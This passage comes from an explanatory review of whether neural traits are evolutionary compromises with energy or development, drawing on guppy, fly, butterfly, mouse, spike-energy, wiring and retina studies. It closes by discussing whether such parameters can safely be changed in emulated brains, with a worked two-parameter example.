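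The team also tested untrained fish from the same lines and found no significant difference in preference between large-brained and small-brained fish (p = 0.192). This makes an inborn preference less likely. But a significant difference in trained fish and a non-significant one in untrained fish do not show that the effect of brain size differs between the two groups. To show that, the team would have to compare the two effects directly.

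Kotrschal and colleagues pointed out that the brain regions had kept the same proportions, so the large-brained fish had probably not switched from relying on smell to relying on vision. The fish might still have seen the cards better, but brain size could be a compromise even then, because better vision is also a benefit of a larger brain.

A later experiment makes hunger a less likely explanation for the overall pattern. In *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) had male guppies find their way through a maze to reach females, because males are hard to motivate with food. The large-brained males learned the route faster.

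Another test found no advantage on its main measure. Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020), in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning*, trained 96 female guppies to push aside a red or yellow disc to reach a brine shrimp. After 30 trials they switched the rewarded colour, and they did this ten times. Some animals learn that the colours keep switching and adjust faster each time, but the guppies made more errors as the reversals went on. Brain size had no significant effect on this trend (p = 0.68) or on learning the first colour.

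Within each reversal, the large-brained females improved more steeply. They also made more errors on the first trial after a switch, which Boussard and colleagues interpret as better memory for the old rule. Because both groups performed equally well by the last day of a reversal, the group that started lower had to improve more. The two results are therefore weaker evidence for faster learning and better memory than two independent findings would be.

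Boussard and colleagues also cite experiments in which brain size affected survival when predators were present. If large-brained females survive better but have fewer young, the best brain size depends on how dangerous the stream is. The laboratory results do not show which brain size would leave the most descendants in the wild.

### Is energy the reason for the cost?

The smaller guts suggest that the brain and the gut compete for energy, but the genes behind the larger brains could also have affected the gut directly. Chen and colleagues compared gene activity in the telencephalon, the front part of the brain, between large-brained and small-brained adults. Only one gene, *Angiopoietin-1*, differed significantly, and it was more active in the large-brained fish. Zebrafish larvae had smaller brains when the team partly blocked this gene, and supplying the gene's product restored brain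 size.

*Angiopoietin-1* regulates the growth of blood vessels, and blocking it more strongly in zebrafish also caused severe swelling around the heart. Since the gene affects more than the brain, some of the reductions in the guppies' gut size and fertility could come from pleiotropy. This is a guess, because the zebrafish experiment did not examine guts or fertility.

Raising both kinds of line on different amounts of food would help to distinguish between the explanations. If energy is the constraint, the difference in offspring should shrink as food becomes more plentiful. Extra food should have less effect if the gene harms reproduction in some other way. National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* quotes Aiello, who was wary of applying the result to other animals and wanted to see similar experiments in mammals such as mice.

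### A larger telencephalon with no obvious cost

In *Rapid mosaic brain evolution under artificial selection for relative telencephalon size*, Fong, Rogell and colleagues (2021) used a similar design but selected for the size of the telencephalon relative to the rest of the brain. Fish use this region for learning and navigation. After four generations, its size differed by about 10 per cent between the two kinds of line, while no other region differed significantly. One brain region can therefore evolve separately in guppies, even though the sizes of brain regions scale tightly with one another across species.

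| | Lines bred for brain size | Lines bred for telencephalon size |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between large and small lines | About 9 per cent after two generations | About 10 per cent after four generations |
| Gut | Smaller in large-brained lines | No trade-off reported |
| Number of offspring | Lower in large-brained lines | No significant difference |

The failure to find drawbacks is weak evidence that a larger telencephalon has none. Fong and colleagues' 95 per cent interval for the difference in offspring number runs from about a fifth fewer in the large-telencephalon lines to about 80 per cent more. The lines also differed less in total brain tissue. If the telencephalon made up a fifth of the brain, for example, enlarging it by 10 per cent would enlarge the whole brain by only 2 per cent. Any drawback proportional to the added tissue would then be less than a quarter of that from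 enlarging the whole brain by 9 per cent. Fong and colleagues add that comfortable laboratory conditions may have hidden a trade-off in energy use.

The trade-off may also have involved another brain region. Boussard, Ahlkvist and colleagues (2025) mention in *Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals* that researchers later found smaller optic tecta, the regions that process vision, in fifth-generation males.

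The same paper reports a benefit. The team released 121 shoals of eight fish into a Y-shaped maze with a model predator in one arm. In the large-telencephalon lines, most of the fish in a shoal had reached the safe arm after 50 seconds on average, compared with 75 seconds in the small-telencephalon lines. The number of fish that chose the safe arm first did not differ significantly. The large-telencephalon shoals also swam faster in the maze, although the same shoals had not differed in speed in an open arena. Boussard and colleagues think faster decisions explain the result. Triki, Fong and colleagues found that telencephalon size also affected executive functions, the mental processes that control goal-directed behaviour.

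If a larger telencephalon has these benefits and no drawbacks, it is unclear why wild guppies have not evolved one. Fong and colleagues compared their lines with 187 wild females from 16 places in Trinidad. The unselected laboratory fish resembled the wild fish most closely, while the up-selected lines had a larger telencephalon. Perhaps the laboratory tests missed a drawback, or the benefits are smaller in a stream than in a maze.

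### A fly wing that returned to its old proportions

Experimenters can look for a hidden disadvantage of an artificially selected change by stopping the selection and seeing whether the trait changes back. In 2015 Geir Bolstad and colleagues did this with fruit flies, studying how the length of one wing vein scales with wing size. The slope of this relation within a species had hardly changed across 111 species separated by at least 50 million years of evolution. Biologists had long suspected that development prevents such slopes from changing.

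A slope describes a population, not a single fly, so the team could not pick the flies with the steepest one. To make the slope steeper, they bred from large flies with relatively long veins and small flies with relatively short ones. To make it shallower, they bred from large flies with relatively short veins and small flies with relatively long ones. They mated large flies with small ones to limit chance associations between the genes for wing size and those for vein length.

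After 26 generations, the slope in females had risen from 1.09 to 1.42 in the up-selected lines and fallen to 0.78 in the down-selected lines. A wing 10 per cent larger would originally have had a vein about 11 per cent longer, compared with about 14 per cent in the up-selected lines and 8 per cent in the down-selected lines. These slopes were at the outer edge of the range in the 111 species, so a complete lack of genetic variation cannot explain why the slope had stayed the same for so long.

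When selection stopped, the slopes moved back towards their original value. If the new slopes had been harmless, they should have stayed about the same or drifted in either direction. The return was clearest in the up-selected lines, whose slopes fell at least as fast as they had risen. In the down-selected lines it was slower, and the estimate was too uncertain to show that the slopes had returned at all.

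Bolstad and colleagues considered whether some of the original change might have come from temporary associations between genes, which break up when flies mate at random. They estimated that this could account for only about 14 to 20 per cent of the response, though with a large margin of error. They also considered natural selection for a wing that works well, but a second experiment made this less likely. In that experiment, they selected for longer or shorter veins at a given wing size, which raises or lowers the line without changing its slope. Seven generations of selection changed the average vein length by 6 to 9 per cent, and most of this change remained after 16 generations without selection. These wings differed more from the original shape than those in the slope experiment, so wing shape seemed to matter little to flies living in laboratory vials.

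The remaining explanation is pleiotropy. The genes that changed the slope may also have harmed other traits, so that selection on those traits brought the slope back. The team inferred this by elimination and did not identify the other traits. If the team is right, selection has kept the slope constant for reasons that may be unrelated to wings. The slope would then be a compromise only if a different slope made a better wing, which the experiment did not test.

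Development may still limit some of the variation. When the team starved larvae from the selected lines during the last two days of growth, the difference between the steep and shallow lines almost disappeared. Selection had apparently changed only a late stage of growth, which the starved larvae missed. In separate populations where the team starved half the larvae in every generation, the slope did not respond to selection.

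Later work on fly wings suggests other ways selection could act. *Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings* (2026) argues that selection on the wing most likely acts mainly on size, and that some apparent selection on shape may be an indirect effect. *Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings* suggests that long-term selection for good proportions may have shaped development so that it now produces mostly variants with those proportions. A developmental bias could then be the result of past selection and still limit what evolves next.

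### Butterflies in a mating contest

Vials protect flies from many of the pressures they would meet outdoors. Researchers working with the African butterfly *Bicyclus anynana* bred animals whose forewings were unusually large or small for their hindwings, then tested them under more natural conditions. The sizes of the two wings normally vary together very closely, but their proportions changed quickly under selection, so development was not preventing the change.

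The researchers then let males with the new proportions compete with ordinary males for mates in a natural setting. The ordinary males had more success than males with either kind of altered wing. This is direct evidence of stabilising selection, which would have been hard to detect without the rare proportions the researchers had bred.

The butterflies also show why the changed vein lengths in the fly experiment might not have lasted in the wild. A change that does no harm in a vial could still make an insect worse at flying or courting. The guppies' larger telencephalon might not have lasted in the wild either, for the same reason: it could do harm that the experiment didn't reveal.

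Neither wing experiment measured the energy supply. The mating contest showed that the usual proportions worked better than the alternatives, but the usual wing could still be either the best design for flight or a compromise between flight and something else.

### Hungry mice see less precisely

Zahid Padamsey and colleagues (2022) reduced the energy supply of male mice by restricting their food for two to three weeks, so that the mice lost about 15 per cent of their weight. The team then recorded from cells in the visual cortex. The synapses that excite these cells had a lower conductance in the hungry mice than in mice that ate freely, and the team calculated that the hungry mice's synapses used 29 per cent less energy.

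The cells still fired about as often as before, because two other changes compensated. Their membranes had a higher electrical resistance, so a given current changed the voltage more, and their resting voltage was closer to the firing threshold. But these changes also made the cells' responses more variable, so they were more likely to fire in response to an edge at the wrong angle. The cells now responded to a 32 per cent wider range of angles, and the hungry mice were worse at telling similar angles apart.

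When energy became scarcer, the conductance fell and the cells lost precision, as the formula predicts for a compromise with energy. This pattern also fits the results from the rat relay synapse and the synapse model by Malkin and colleagues. It does not test that model directly, because the model concerns the release of transmitter, while in the mice the strength of the receiving cell's response to transmitter changed.

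Fat tissue releases the hormone leptin, and the level in the blood falls when an animal loses fat. When food-restricted mice received leptin, their cells regained their precision, which is evidence that hunger had not simply damaged the cells. The hungry brain was still capable of precise vision, and a signal about the body's reserves seems to have made it save energy.

The firing rate did not fall, although many theories treat low firing rates as a way to save energy. This shows that a shortage of energy can change one parameter and leave another in the same cell almost unchanged, so each parameter needs its own test. A steady rate is not proof of a functional optimum, since feedback could hold the rate steady at any level.

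In a 2024 study, Padamsey and colleagues found that the visual cortex was more resilient to food restriction in female mice than in males. In females, neither its energy use nor the precision of its cells changed significantly. The females' leptin levels also did not fall significantly, so their brains may never have received the signal to save energy. Females might protect vision and save energy elsewhere, or they might start saving energy only after a more severe shortage. The direct evidence that this kind of precision is a compromise with energy therefore comes from males.

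The result implies that in well-fed males, precise vision uses energy that the brain can save when food is short. If hungry synapses use 29 per cent less energy, well-fed ones use about 40 per cent more than hungry ones. The experiment does not show whether unlimited energy would make vision sharper still, because it only reduced the energy supply below that of an ordinary well-fed mouse. Even a mouse with unlimited food has to digest it and deliver fuel to its neurons, and its brain may be unable to respond to a surplus larger than its ancestors ever had. The well-fed conductance could therefore be close to the functional optimum or well below it.

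The result also matters for the data used to build emulations, because neuroscientists often restrict an animal's food so that it will work for rewards. Recordings from a hungry male mouse might capture the energy-saving state, and an emulation built from them would then have less precise vision than the mouse had when well fed.

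## How have verdicts on particular neural traits held up as evidence grew?

The evidence that the precision of vision in male mice is a compromise with energy use is only a few years old, so few researchers have had a chance to challenge it. Later measurements have contradicted or qualified some older verdicts, including those on the energy a neuron uses to send a spike, the positions of neurons in the nervous system, and the vertebrate retina, whose light receptors lie behind other cells.

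### The energy of a spike

A neuron's membrane stores electric charge. To raise the voltage during a spike, sodium ions have to carry in at least this much charge per unit area:

$$Q_{\min} = C\,\Delta V$$

The minimum sodium charge needed for a spike is CΔV, where C is the membrane's capacitance and ΔV is the height of the spike. With the usual capacitance of 1 microfarad per square centimetre, a 100-millivolt spike needs at least 100 nanocoulombs per square centimetre. Potassium ions then flow out and bring the voltage back down. If they start to leave while sodium is still entering, the two currents partly cancel, and more sodium than the minimum has to enter. The cell uses energy to pump the sodium back out, so dividing the sodium that enters by the minimum gives a measure of waste.

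In the 1970s Alan Hodgkin calculated that the squid giant axon takes in about four times the minimum sodium needed for a spike. In *Neurons don't waste energy*, Akst quotes the neuroscientist Michael Häusser, who compared the overlap between the sodium and potassium currents to hitting the gas and the brake at the same time. In 2001 David Attwell and Simon Laughlin drew up an energy budget for the grey matter of the rat brain. Sengupta, Stemmler and colleagues (2010) explain in *Action Potential Energy Efficiency Varies Among Neuron Types in Vertebrates and Invertebrates* that nobody had measured the currents in the relevant axons, so Attwell and Laughlin used the squid's factor of four. They concluded that spikes use significantly more energy than synapses. The verdict that mammalian spikes are wasteful therefore depended on data from one very large axon in a cold-blooded animal.

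Two sets of recordings contradicted it. Alle, Roth and Geiger (2009), in *Energy-efficient action potentials in hippocampal mossy fibers*, studied thin axons in the rat hippocampus. They recorded a spike, removed a small patch of the axon's membrane, and replayed the spike's voltage across the patch to measure each current separately. The sodium current had almost finished before the potassium current began, and sodium entry was only 1.3 times the minimum. Carter and Bean (2009), in *Sodium entry during action potentials of mammalian central neurons*, found that pyramidal neurons in mouse cortex took in about 25 per cent more sodium than the minimum.

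Sengupta and colleagues then compared published models of seven neurons. They also searched for the channel densities and speeds that would let in the least sodium while keeping the spike at its original height.

| Model neuron | Sodium entering (nC/cm²) | Ratio to the minimum | Ratio after optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squid giant axon at 6.3°C | 1,098 | 11.2 | 2.7 |
| Crab leg motor neuron | 364 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
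| Honeybee Kenyon cell | 186 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Mouse fast-spiking interneuron | 315 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Rat hippocampal interneuron | 76 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Rat cerebellar granule cell | 72 | 1.0 | Not optimised |
| Mouse thalamic relay neuron | 65 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The relay neuron could hardly have used less sodium, while the squid axon could have used three quarters less. But this optimum depends on a fixed spike height. When the team allowed shorter spikes, the optimum was always the shortest one permitted, because a shorter spike needs less charge. Researchers also can't judge waste from a spike's shape. The team built two model spikes of similar height and width, and one let in about three quarters more sodium than the other.

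Temperature accounts for part of the difference between squid and mammals. Ion channels work faster when warm, which shortens the overlap between the currents. Running the squid model at 18°C instead of 6.3°C lowered its ratio from 11.2 to 3.85, close to Hodgkin's figure. Yu (2012), in *Temperature-fastened sodium inactivation accounts for energy efficient cortical action potentials*, found that the ratio in a model cortical axon also approached 1 as the temperature rose. But temperature cannot explain the whole difference, because the mammalian models in the table used data gathered at room temperature and three of them were still efficient.

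The extra sodium may also benefit the squid, because a higher density of channels makes a spike travel faster and the giant axon triggers the animal's escape. In *The metabolic energy cost of action potential velocity*, Crotty divided the energy of the squid's spike into three components and found that one of them, associated with the spike's rising phase and speed, was lowest near the axon's real diameter and channel density. This suggests that the axon uses little energy for its speed. The evidence would be stronger if the total energy had been lowest there, because a modeller who can choose among three components has three chances of finding a match.

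### Fast spikes and a second reversal

Carter and Bean had found that one kind of mammalian neuron, the fast-spiking interneuron, did seem to waste energy. A strong potassium current ends each of its spikes so quickly that many sodium channels have no time to inactivate. These channels are ready for the next spike, but sodium keeps entering while potassium leaves. This looked like a compromise in which the cell used extra energy to fire at high rates.

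However, those measurements came from cell bodies, and more than 95 per cent of this cell type's sodium channels are in the axon. Hu, Roth and colleagues (2018), in *Complementary Tuning of Na+ and K+ Channel Gating*, recorded from the axons at close to body temperature and found a median ratio of about 1.6. Sodium channels in the axon inactivated fully within a quarter of a millisecond of the spike's peak and recovered quickly. The potassium channels opened late enough to keep the overlap between the sodium and potassium currents small.

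Hu and colleagues used a model to show why the earlier reasoning was wrong. A neuron can produce a short spike with a large potassium conductance and sodium channels that inactivate slowly, or with a small potassium conductance and sodium channels that inactivate fast. Only the first combination wastes much sodium. When they varied these two properties in the model from about a third to three times their measured values, the ratio ranged from 1.2 to 4.8. Spikes of the same duration could have very different ratios. In the recordings, the ratio was lower in older animals, even though fast-spiking neurons produce shorter spikes as they mature.

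Not all mammalian spikes are efficient. Hallermann, De Kock and colleagues (2012) found in *State and location dependence of action potential metabolic cost* that, in rat pyramidal neurons, starting a spike and sending it down the axon was inefficient, while the spike that travelled back into the dendrites was efficient. Hu and colleagues put the ratio in these axons at 1.8 to 2.3. Hallermann and colleagues attribute the extra energy use to a trade-off with reliable conduction during rapid firing.

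The lower ratios change other calculations too. With a ratio of 1.2 instead of 4, Sengupta and colleagues estimated that the cortex's energy supply could support an average of 6.8 spikes per second per neuron, up from 4. In the simple model of firing rates described earlier, the most efficient firing probability would rise from 0.033 to about 0.075 if a spike used 33 times as much energy as silence instead of 100 times. The change would be smaller if the energy of a spike includes the energy used at synapses, because these recordings do not alter estimates of synaptic energy use.

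A recent review, *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, accepts that spikes use significantly less energy than the standard budgets predict, and adds that those budgets may have underestimated the energy synapses use to recycle their packets of transmitter. The model in *Shared input and recurrency in neural networks for metabolically efficient information transmission* still uses the old figure, multiplying the minimum sodium by four.

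### Do neurons sit where they need the least wiring?

More than a century ago, Santiago Ramón y Cajal proposed that axons and dendrites are built to save space, time and matter, as *Dendritic and Axonal Wiring Optimization of Cortical GABAergic Interneurons* (Anton-Sanchez, Bielza and colleagues, 2016) recounts. In the 1990s, Christopher Cherniak turned the idea into a strict test. A nervous system's layout is optimal if every possible rearrangement of its parts, with all connections kept, would lengthen the total wiring.

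Cherniak applied this test to the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, whose neurons are grouped into ganglia. Eleven ganglia can be ordered along the body in 39,916,800 ways, few enough for a computer to check them all. Cherniak reported that the real order needed the least wire. Other studies found optimal layouts in small sets of cortical areas in cats and monkeys.

Beth Chen, David Hall and Dmitri Chklovskii (2006) calculated the best position for each neuron along the worm's body. Most neurons were close to their predicted positions, but some were far away. *Total Wiring Length Minimization of C. elegans Neural Network* notes that Chen's team tried several ways of counting wire and got the closest match by squaring the length of each connection.

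A neuron's position can be optimal when wiring is measured by squared length but not when it is measured by length. Suppose a neuron connects to three partners at positions 0, 1 and 8. It needs the least wire at position 1, where the total is 8. The sum of the squared lengths is lowest at position 3, where the total wire is 10. A neuron at position 3 is therefore optimal if long connections should be penalised disproportionately, but uses 25 per cent too much wire if they should not. There may be good reasons to penalise long connections heavily. But if researchers prefer squared lengths because they fit the worm best, the fit is weaker evidence that the worm's layout is optimal, as with any measure a modeller adjusts after seeing the data.

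Kaiser and Hilgetag (2006), in *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections*, reached the opposite verdict from Cherniak's. They used the positions of 277 worm neurons with 2,105 connections and 95 areas of macaque cortex with 2,402 connections. The 95 areas have about 10^148 possible arrangements, too many for any computer to check, so a program repeatedly swapped the positions of three randomly chosen parts. It mostly kept swaps that shortened the wiring, but early on it also accepted some that lengthened it, to avoid getting stuck at a layout that only a larger change could improve. It found layouts with 48 per cent less wire for the worm and 32 per cent less for the macaque.

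These savings may be underestimates, because the program could only swap existing positions. However, the team measured wire as straight lines between cell bodies or areas, and did not know where along a worm neuron each synapse was. Randomly shifting the worm's neurons by about a tenth of its body length made little difference. Swapping a large cortical area with a small one would also displace the areas around them, but limiting swaps to macaque areas of nearly equal size still saved 12.5 per cent.

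The verdict can depend on which alternative layouts researchers test. Of all the possible swaps of two macaque brain areas, 29 per cent shortened the wiring. But when Kaiser and Hilgetag rearranged all the areas at random, every arrangement they sampled needed at least 14 per cent more wire than the real one, a result that on its own would have suggested the real layout was close to optimal. A random rearrangement moves nearly every area at once, so the extra wire from most of the moves outweighs the savings from a few.

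Cherniak's result may still be right for ganglia, which can be in the best order even if many of the neurons inside them are badly placed. Kaiser and Hilgetag also confirmed that the 11 areas at the front of the macaque cortex examined in an earlier study were optimally arranged among themselves. But the layout was not optimal when they included the rest of the cortex, where many connections are long.

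### What the long connections explain

Kaiser and Hilgetag suggested that long connections justify their extra wiring because they reduce the number of steps a signal takes. Each extra step adds delay and noise, and a single synapse can fail to release transmitter 50 to 90 per cent of the time. To test the idea, they kept the neurons in place and replaced the connections with the same number of links between near neighbours. Total wiring length fell by up to 90 per cent, but signals needed more steps to cross the network.

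Unlike this experiment, the one that moved the neurons kept their connections, so the shorter layouts that Kaiser and Hilgetag found would not have changed the number of processing steps between any two neurons. The need for few steps can explain why distant parts of the brain are connected, but not why parts with many connections between them are so far apart. Perhaps neurons have to be near particular muscles or sense organs, or development places them before they form most of their connections.

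The evidence that brains evolved to reduce the number of steps is also weaker than it looks. The real networks scored close to 0 on a scale from 0 (the fewest steps possible) to 1 (the most), but networks with the same number of connections placed at random scored only about 0.01 to 0.02. Almost any network with enough long connections has short paths, so short paths alone are not evidence that selection favored them.

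Researchers have since extended the finding to people. *Nonoptimal component placement of the human connectome supports variable brain dynamics* reports that all 280 brains in its sample could have had shorter wiring. Its simulations suggest that the real layout supports patterns of activity that benefit thinking, which might explain the extra wire, but this explanation has not been tested. Saving wire still plausibly influences where neurons are, and the layouts of some small circuits do seem optimal. But the evidence contradicts the claim that whole nervous systems use as little wire as their connections allow. No one has shown which constraint or benefit accounts for the extra wire.

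### The retina that faces backwards

The rods and cones of a vertebrate eye pass their signals to bipolar cells, which pass them to ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Light travels in the opposite direction, crossing the ganglion and bipolar cells before it reaches the rods and cones.

Richard Dawkins used this arrangement in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) as an example of something no engineer would design, though he thought it probably did little harm to the image. Many biologists have called it an accident of history, based on how the retina grows out of the embryonic brain and on a comparison with the octopus, whose receptors face the light.

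The verdict is that the retina faces backwards because of how it develops, and that vertebrates would see better if it faced forwards. Most of the new evidence concerns the second claim.

In 2007 Kristian Franze and colleagues studied Müller cells, long, funnel-shaped glial (non-neuronal) cells that run through the retina from front to back. The cells bend light more strongly than the tissue around them, as the glass core of an optical fibre does. When the team held single cells between two laser beams, the cells guided the light along their length. In the retina they could therefore carry light past the other layers with little scattering.

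Later work extended the result to other animals. The review *In vivo cellular-resolution imaging of retina* reports signs of light-guiding in Müller cells from monkeys and humans, and similar results in guinea pigs. *The anatomy of the foveola reinvestigated* describes Müller cells with the characteristics of optical fibres at the centre of the monkey fovea, the small pit where vision is sharpest. Another review, *Contribution of Müller Cells in the Diabetic Retinopathy Development*, describes the cells' ability to guide light as important for visual acuity.

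These findings show that a backward-facing retina harms vision less than its anatomy suggests, but not that it is better than a forward-facing one, which would not need cells to carry light past other neurons. The fovea suggests that the overlying layers do some harm, because they are pushed aside there and light reaches the cones more directly.

Saving space, by contrast, is an advantage over a forward-facing retina. An eye needs a certain distance between the lens and the receptors to form a sharp image. Ronald Kröger and Oliver Biehlmaier pointed out in 2009 that a backward-facing retina can fit its neurons into this gap. In a forward-facing retina, the same neurons would have to sit behind the receptors, which would make the eye larger.

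A rough calculation shows when this would matter. Treat the eye as a sphere with its receptors at a distance R from the centre, and suppose that the other retinal layers are 0.2 millimetres thick. Moving them behind the receptors increases the volume of the eye by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{R+0.2}{R}\right)^3$$

The increase is about 5 per cent for R = 12 millimetres, roughly the size of a human eye, and about 73 per cent for R = 1 millimetre. The advantage could be important to a small fish but hardly noticeable in a person. An octopus avoids the problem by doing most of this processing in the brain behind the eye, but the neurons still take up space there.

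### Can a benefit today refute an accidental origin?

Neither benefit refutes the claim that the retina first faced backwards by accident, because a trait's present use doesn't show why it first arose. Müller cells may have become good light guides precisely because the retina already faced the wrong way, and selection favoured any change that reduced the harm. The saved space could also have been a lucky side effect. An accidental origin would not make the arrangement a bad one for vertebrates today.

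Evidence about the origin of the backward-facing retina is hard to get because all living vertebrates inherited it from a common ancestor, so it counts as a single evolutionary event. If it had evolved many times, biologists could check whether it did so more often in animals with small eyes. Finding out how the eyes of the earliest vertebrates and their nearest relatives developed would help more than further measurements of light in living retinas. For example, if the earliest vertebrates had very small eyes, selection for saving space would be a more plausible explanation.

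For now, development remains a good explanation of why the retina faces backwards, but the claim that this makes it a bad design is much weaker than it was. If the main advantage turns out to be saving space, the arrangement is a compromise with limited space, and a forward-facing retina might do as well or better in an eye of unlimited size.

### Why the verdicts changed

Direct recordings, first from mammalian neurons and then from the part of the cell that contains most of the channels, changed the verdict on spikes. The verdict on wiring changed when researchers had the positions of many more parts and a program that searched for improvements. Optical measurements of single cells changed opinions about how much harm the retina's arrangement does, but the question of its origin changed little.

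In the first two cases, much of the original evidence was sound. The squid axon at 18°C still has a ratio of about four, and the worm's ganglia may still be in the best order. The mistake was extending the results to other animals, other parts of the cell or finer scales.

Three cases are too few to show how often such verdicts are wrong. They are also well known because people disputed them, and a verdict that every later study confirmed would have attracted less attention. To estimate an error rate, someone would have to list many verdicts without knowing whether they had held up, and then check how many had.

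## If a trait is a compromise, is it safe to change in an emulated brain?

Suppose later evidence confirms that a neural parameter is a compromise with scarce energy. An emulation uses no glucose, so changing the parameter might look useful and safe. People have long debated similar reasoning about enhancing humans with drugs or genetic engineering, and Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) developed a rule of thumb for it in *The Wisdom of Nature*.

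### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Bostrom and Sandberg define an enhancement as an intervention that makes some part of a person work better than it does in its normal healthy state, or adds a new ability. Their evolutionary optimality challenge is to explain why, if a change would be an enhancement, people have not already evolved to be that way. If nobody can explain this, the change may well have an unnoticed drawback. Bostrom and Sandberg describe three kinds of explanation.

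One is that the trade-offs have changed. The human brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, or about 60 per cent in newborns. A more capable brain that needed more fuel could have been a disadvantage when food was scarce but could be an advantage now. Caesarean sections have also loosened the limit the birth canal sets on the size of a baby's head.

Another answer, value discordance, is that selection favours reproduction, while people also value other things. People use contraception, for example. They also get used to good experiences and soon want more, which may have helped their ancestors compete but does little for happiness.

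The remaining answer is that evolution works under restrictions that engineers can avoid. For example, it cannot make silicon chips. It can also get stuck: a smaller appendix is more prone to infection, so selection may be unable to gradually shrink the organ away, even if people would be better off without it. Evolution is also slow. A mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent takes about 9,200 generations to spread from one in 10,000 to half the population.

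A compromise with energy fits the first kind of answer, and a limit set by development fits the last. A reader of *The Evolutionary Heuristic and Rationality Techniques*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the border between the two is fuzzy. Running a brain in software involves both, because it removes the need for glucose and allows parameter values that no embryo could produce.

Bostrom and Sandberg recommend the challenge as a supplement to trials, because a good answer doesn't prove that a change will work. Their example is sleep. If people slept only to save energy, those with plenty of food could safely sleep less. But sleep has other functions, which scientists understand poorly, so sleeping less could do harm beyond using more calories. An emulated brain might need sleep for those functions too.

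### Does a trait's history predict the effect of changing it?

The philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan criticised this approach in *Breaking evolution's chains* (2011). They reject the comparison of natural selection to a master engineer, and argue that rules of caution based on evolutionary history exaggerate what selection achieves in the same way. *The Promise of CRISPR for Human Germline Editing* reports that they list a dozen deficiencies of evolution. They also argue that the function for which selection favoured a trait is only indirect, and possibly misleading, evidence of what altering the trait will do. They would judge a change by the causes and effects involved in an organism's development.

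The charge of exaggeration is only partly fair. Bostrom and Sandberg do compare evolution to a great engineer, but much of their chapter is about where the comparison fails. In another version of their paper, Powell and Buchanan themselves find some truth in appeals to the wisdom of nature and call for rules of caution.

The objection about causes is harder to answer, especially for an emulated adult. If a rat were born with an unusually strong relay synapse, cells further along the pathway could learn to use its signals as the rat grew up. In an emulation of an ordinary adult rat, those cells would have spent a lifetime receiving weaker signals. Strengthening the synapse could therefore have different effects, even though its evolutionary history is the same in both cases.

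Buchanan has also argued that organisms are not like houses of cards. As Fabiano (2020) summarises the argument in *The fragility of moral traits to technological interventions*, organisms often have more than one way to perform a function, their systems are partly independent, and many small genetic changes have no visible effect. Fabiano replies that these protections evolved against recurring threats, such as common mutations, and that organisms have never been under selection to withstand deliberate redesign.

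Both could be right about neural parameters, but for changes of different sizes. Mutations that slightly change the density of an ion channel must have occurred many times, so brains may well tolerate small changes. It is much less likely that any animal's ancestors survived a sudden doubling of every synapse of one type.

### From compromise to safety

The argument that a compromise is safe to change has four steps:

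1. The parameter's value is a compromise with a constraint.
2. The emulation lacks that constraint.
3. The best value of the parameter has therefore moved.
4. Moving the parameter to its new best value is therefore safe.

Step 1 is often uncertain. The low density of ion channels in some human neurons, for example, might save energy or keep the dendrites usefully isolated. When plausible explanations conflict like this, Bostrom and Sandberg recommend weighing the odds, looking for more evidence or trying a different change.

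Step 2 can fail even though software needs no food. A detailed emulation might include ion pumps with a limited capacity. If its neurons fired too fast for the pumps, the simulated ion gradients would run down as real ones do. The emulation might also include the brain's response to hunger, which depends partly on leptin, a hormone that reflects fat reserves. If the builders of an emulated male mouse set its leptin level too low, its brain could keep saving energy by making vision less precise.

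Step 3 follows from the definition of a compromise, as long as the constraint is completely gone. But "the best value" of a parameter could mean its value in the best combination of parameters or its best value with the others unchanged. Selection tends to favour good combinations, because other parameters have time to adjust over many generations. Someone who edits a single parameter needs to know its best value with the others unchanged, which can be very different from its value in the best combination.

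### Two parameters that have to match

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a neuron has two parameters, a and b, and its performance is

$$P = -(a-b)^2 - 0.1\,(a-10)^2$$

The neuron's score, P, falls when a differs from b and when a differs from 10. Suppose each unit of a also carries an energy penalty of 1.2, while b uses no energy. Selection then favours the highest value of P − 1.2a, which occurs when a and b are both 4 and P is −3.6.

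An emulation removes the energy penalty. The best combination is now a = 10 and b = 10, where P is 0, so the first three steps of the argument are correct. But raising a alone to 10 lowers P from −3.6 to −36, because a no longer matches b. If b stays at 4, the best value of a is where the slope of P is zero:

$$-2(a-4) - 0.2(a-10) = 0 \qquad\text{so}\qquad a \approx 4.5$$

This improves P only slightly, to about −3.3. If a rises above about 5.1, the neuron performs worse than it did at the start.

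The energy penalty and the mismatch would each have been enough to keep selection from raising *a* alone to 10, so removing the energy penalty still leaves the mismatch. Bostrom and Sandberg acknowledge that there may be more than one sufficient reason why evolution did not make a change, so a good answer to their challenge does not rule out a further obstacle.

The best value of b also moves from 4 to 10 because b has to match a, even though b uses no energy. Someone who changed only the parameters that use energy would miss this change. Real neurons can have similar mismatches, such as the one Wilbers and colleagues found between the density of sodium channels and their behaviour.

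Small alternating steps would work in the invented neuron. The editor could raise a to its best value for the current value of b, raise b to match, and repeat. Performance would improve at every step. Each round would cover one eleventh of the remaining distance to 10, so both parameters would pass 9 after 19 rounds. But the editor has to know that b is the parameter to adjust, and a parameter in a real neuron may have to match dozens of others.

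### How large a step is safe?

The size of a safe step in the example depends on how much a mismatch matters. Suppose k is the weight given to it, so that

$$P = -k\,(a-b)^2 - 0.1\,(a-10)^2$$

The table shows what happens when b stays at 4.

| Weight of a mismatch, k | Best value of a | Highest a that does no harm | Performance if a is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 10 | −3.6 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 5.1 | −36 |
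| 10 | 4.06 | 4.12 | −360 |

With the same energy penalty, selection would bring all three neurons to a = b = 4, and without the penalty all three would work best at 10. The evidence that a is a compromise could therefore be the same for all three, although raising a to 10 is harmless in one neuron and disastrous in another. To estimate k, researchers would have to change a while keeping b fixed, which they could try in a simulation.

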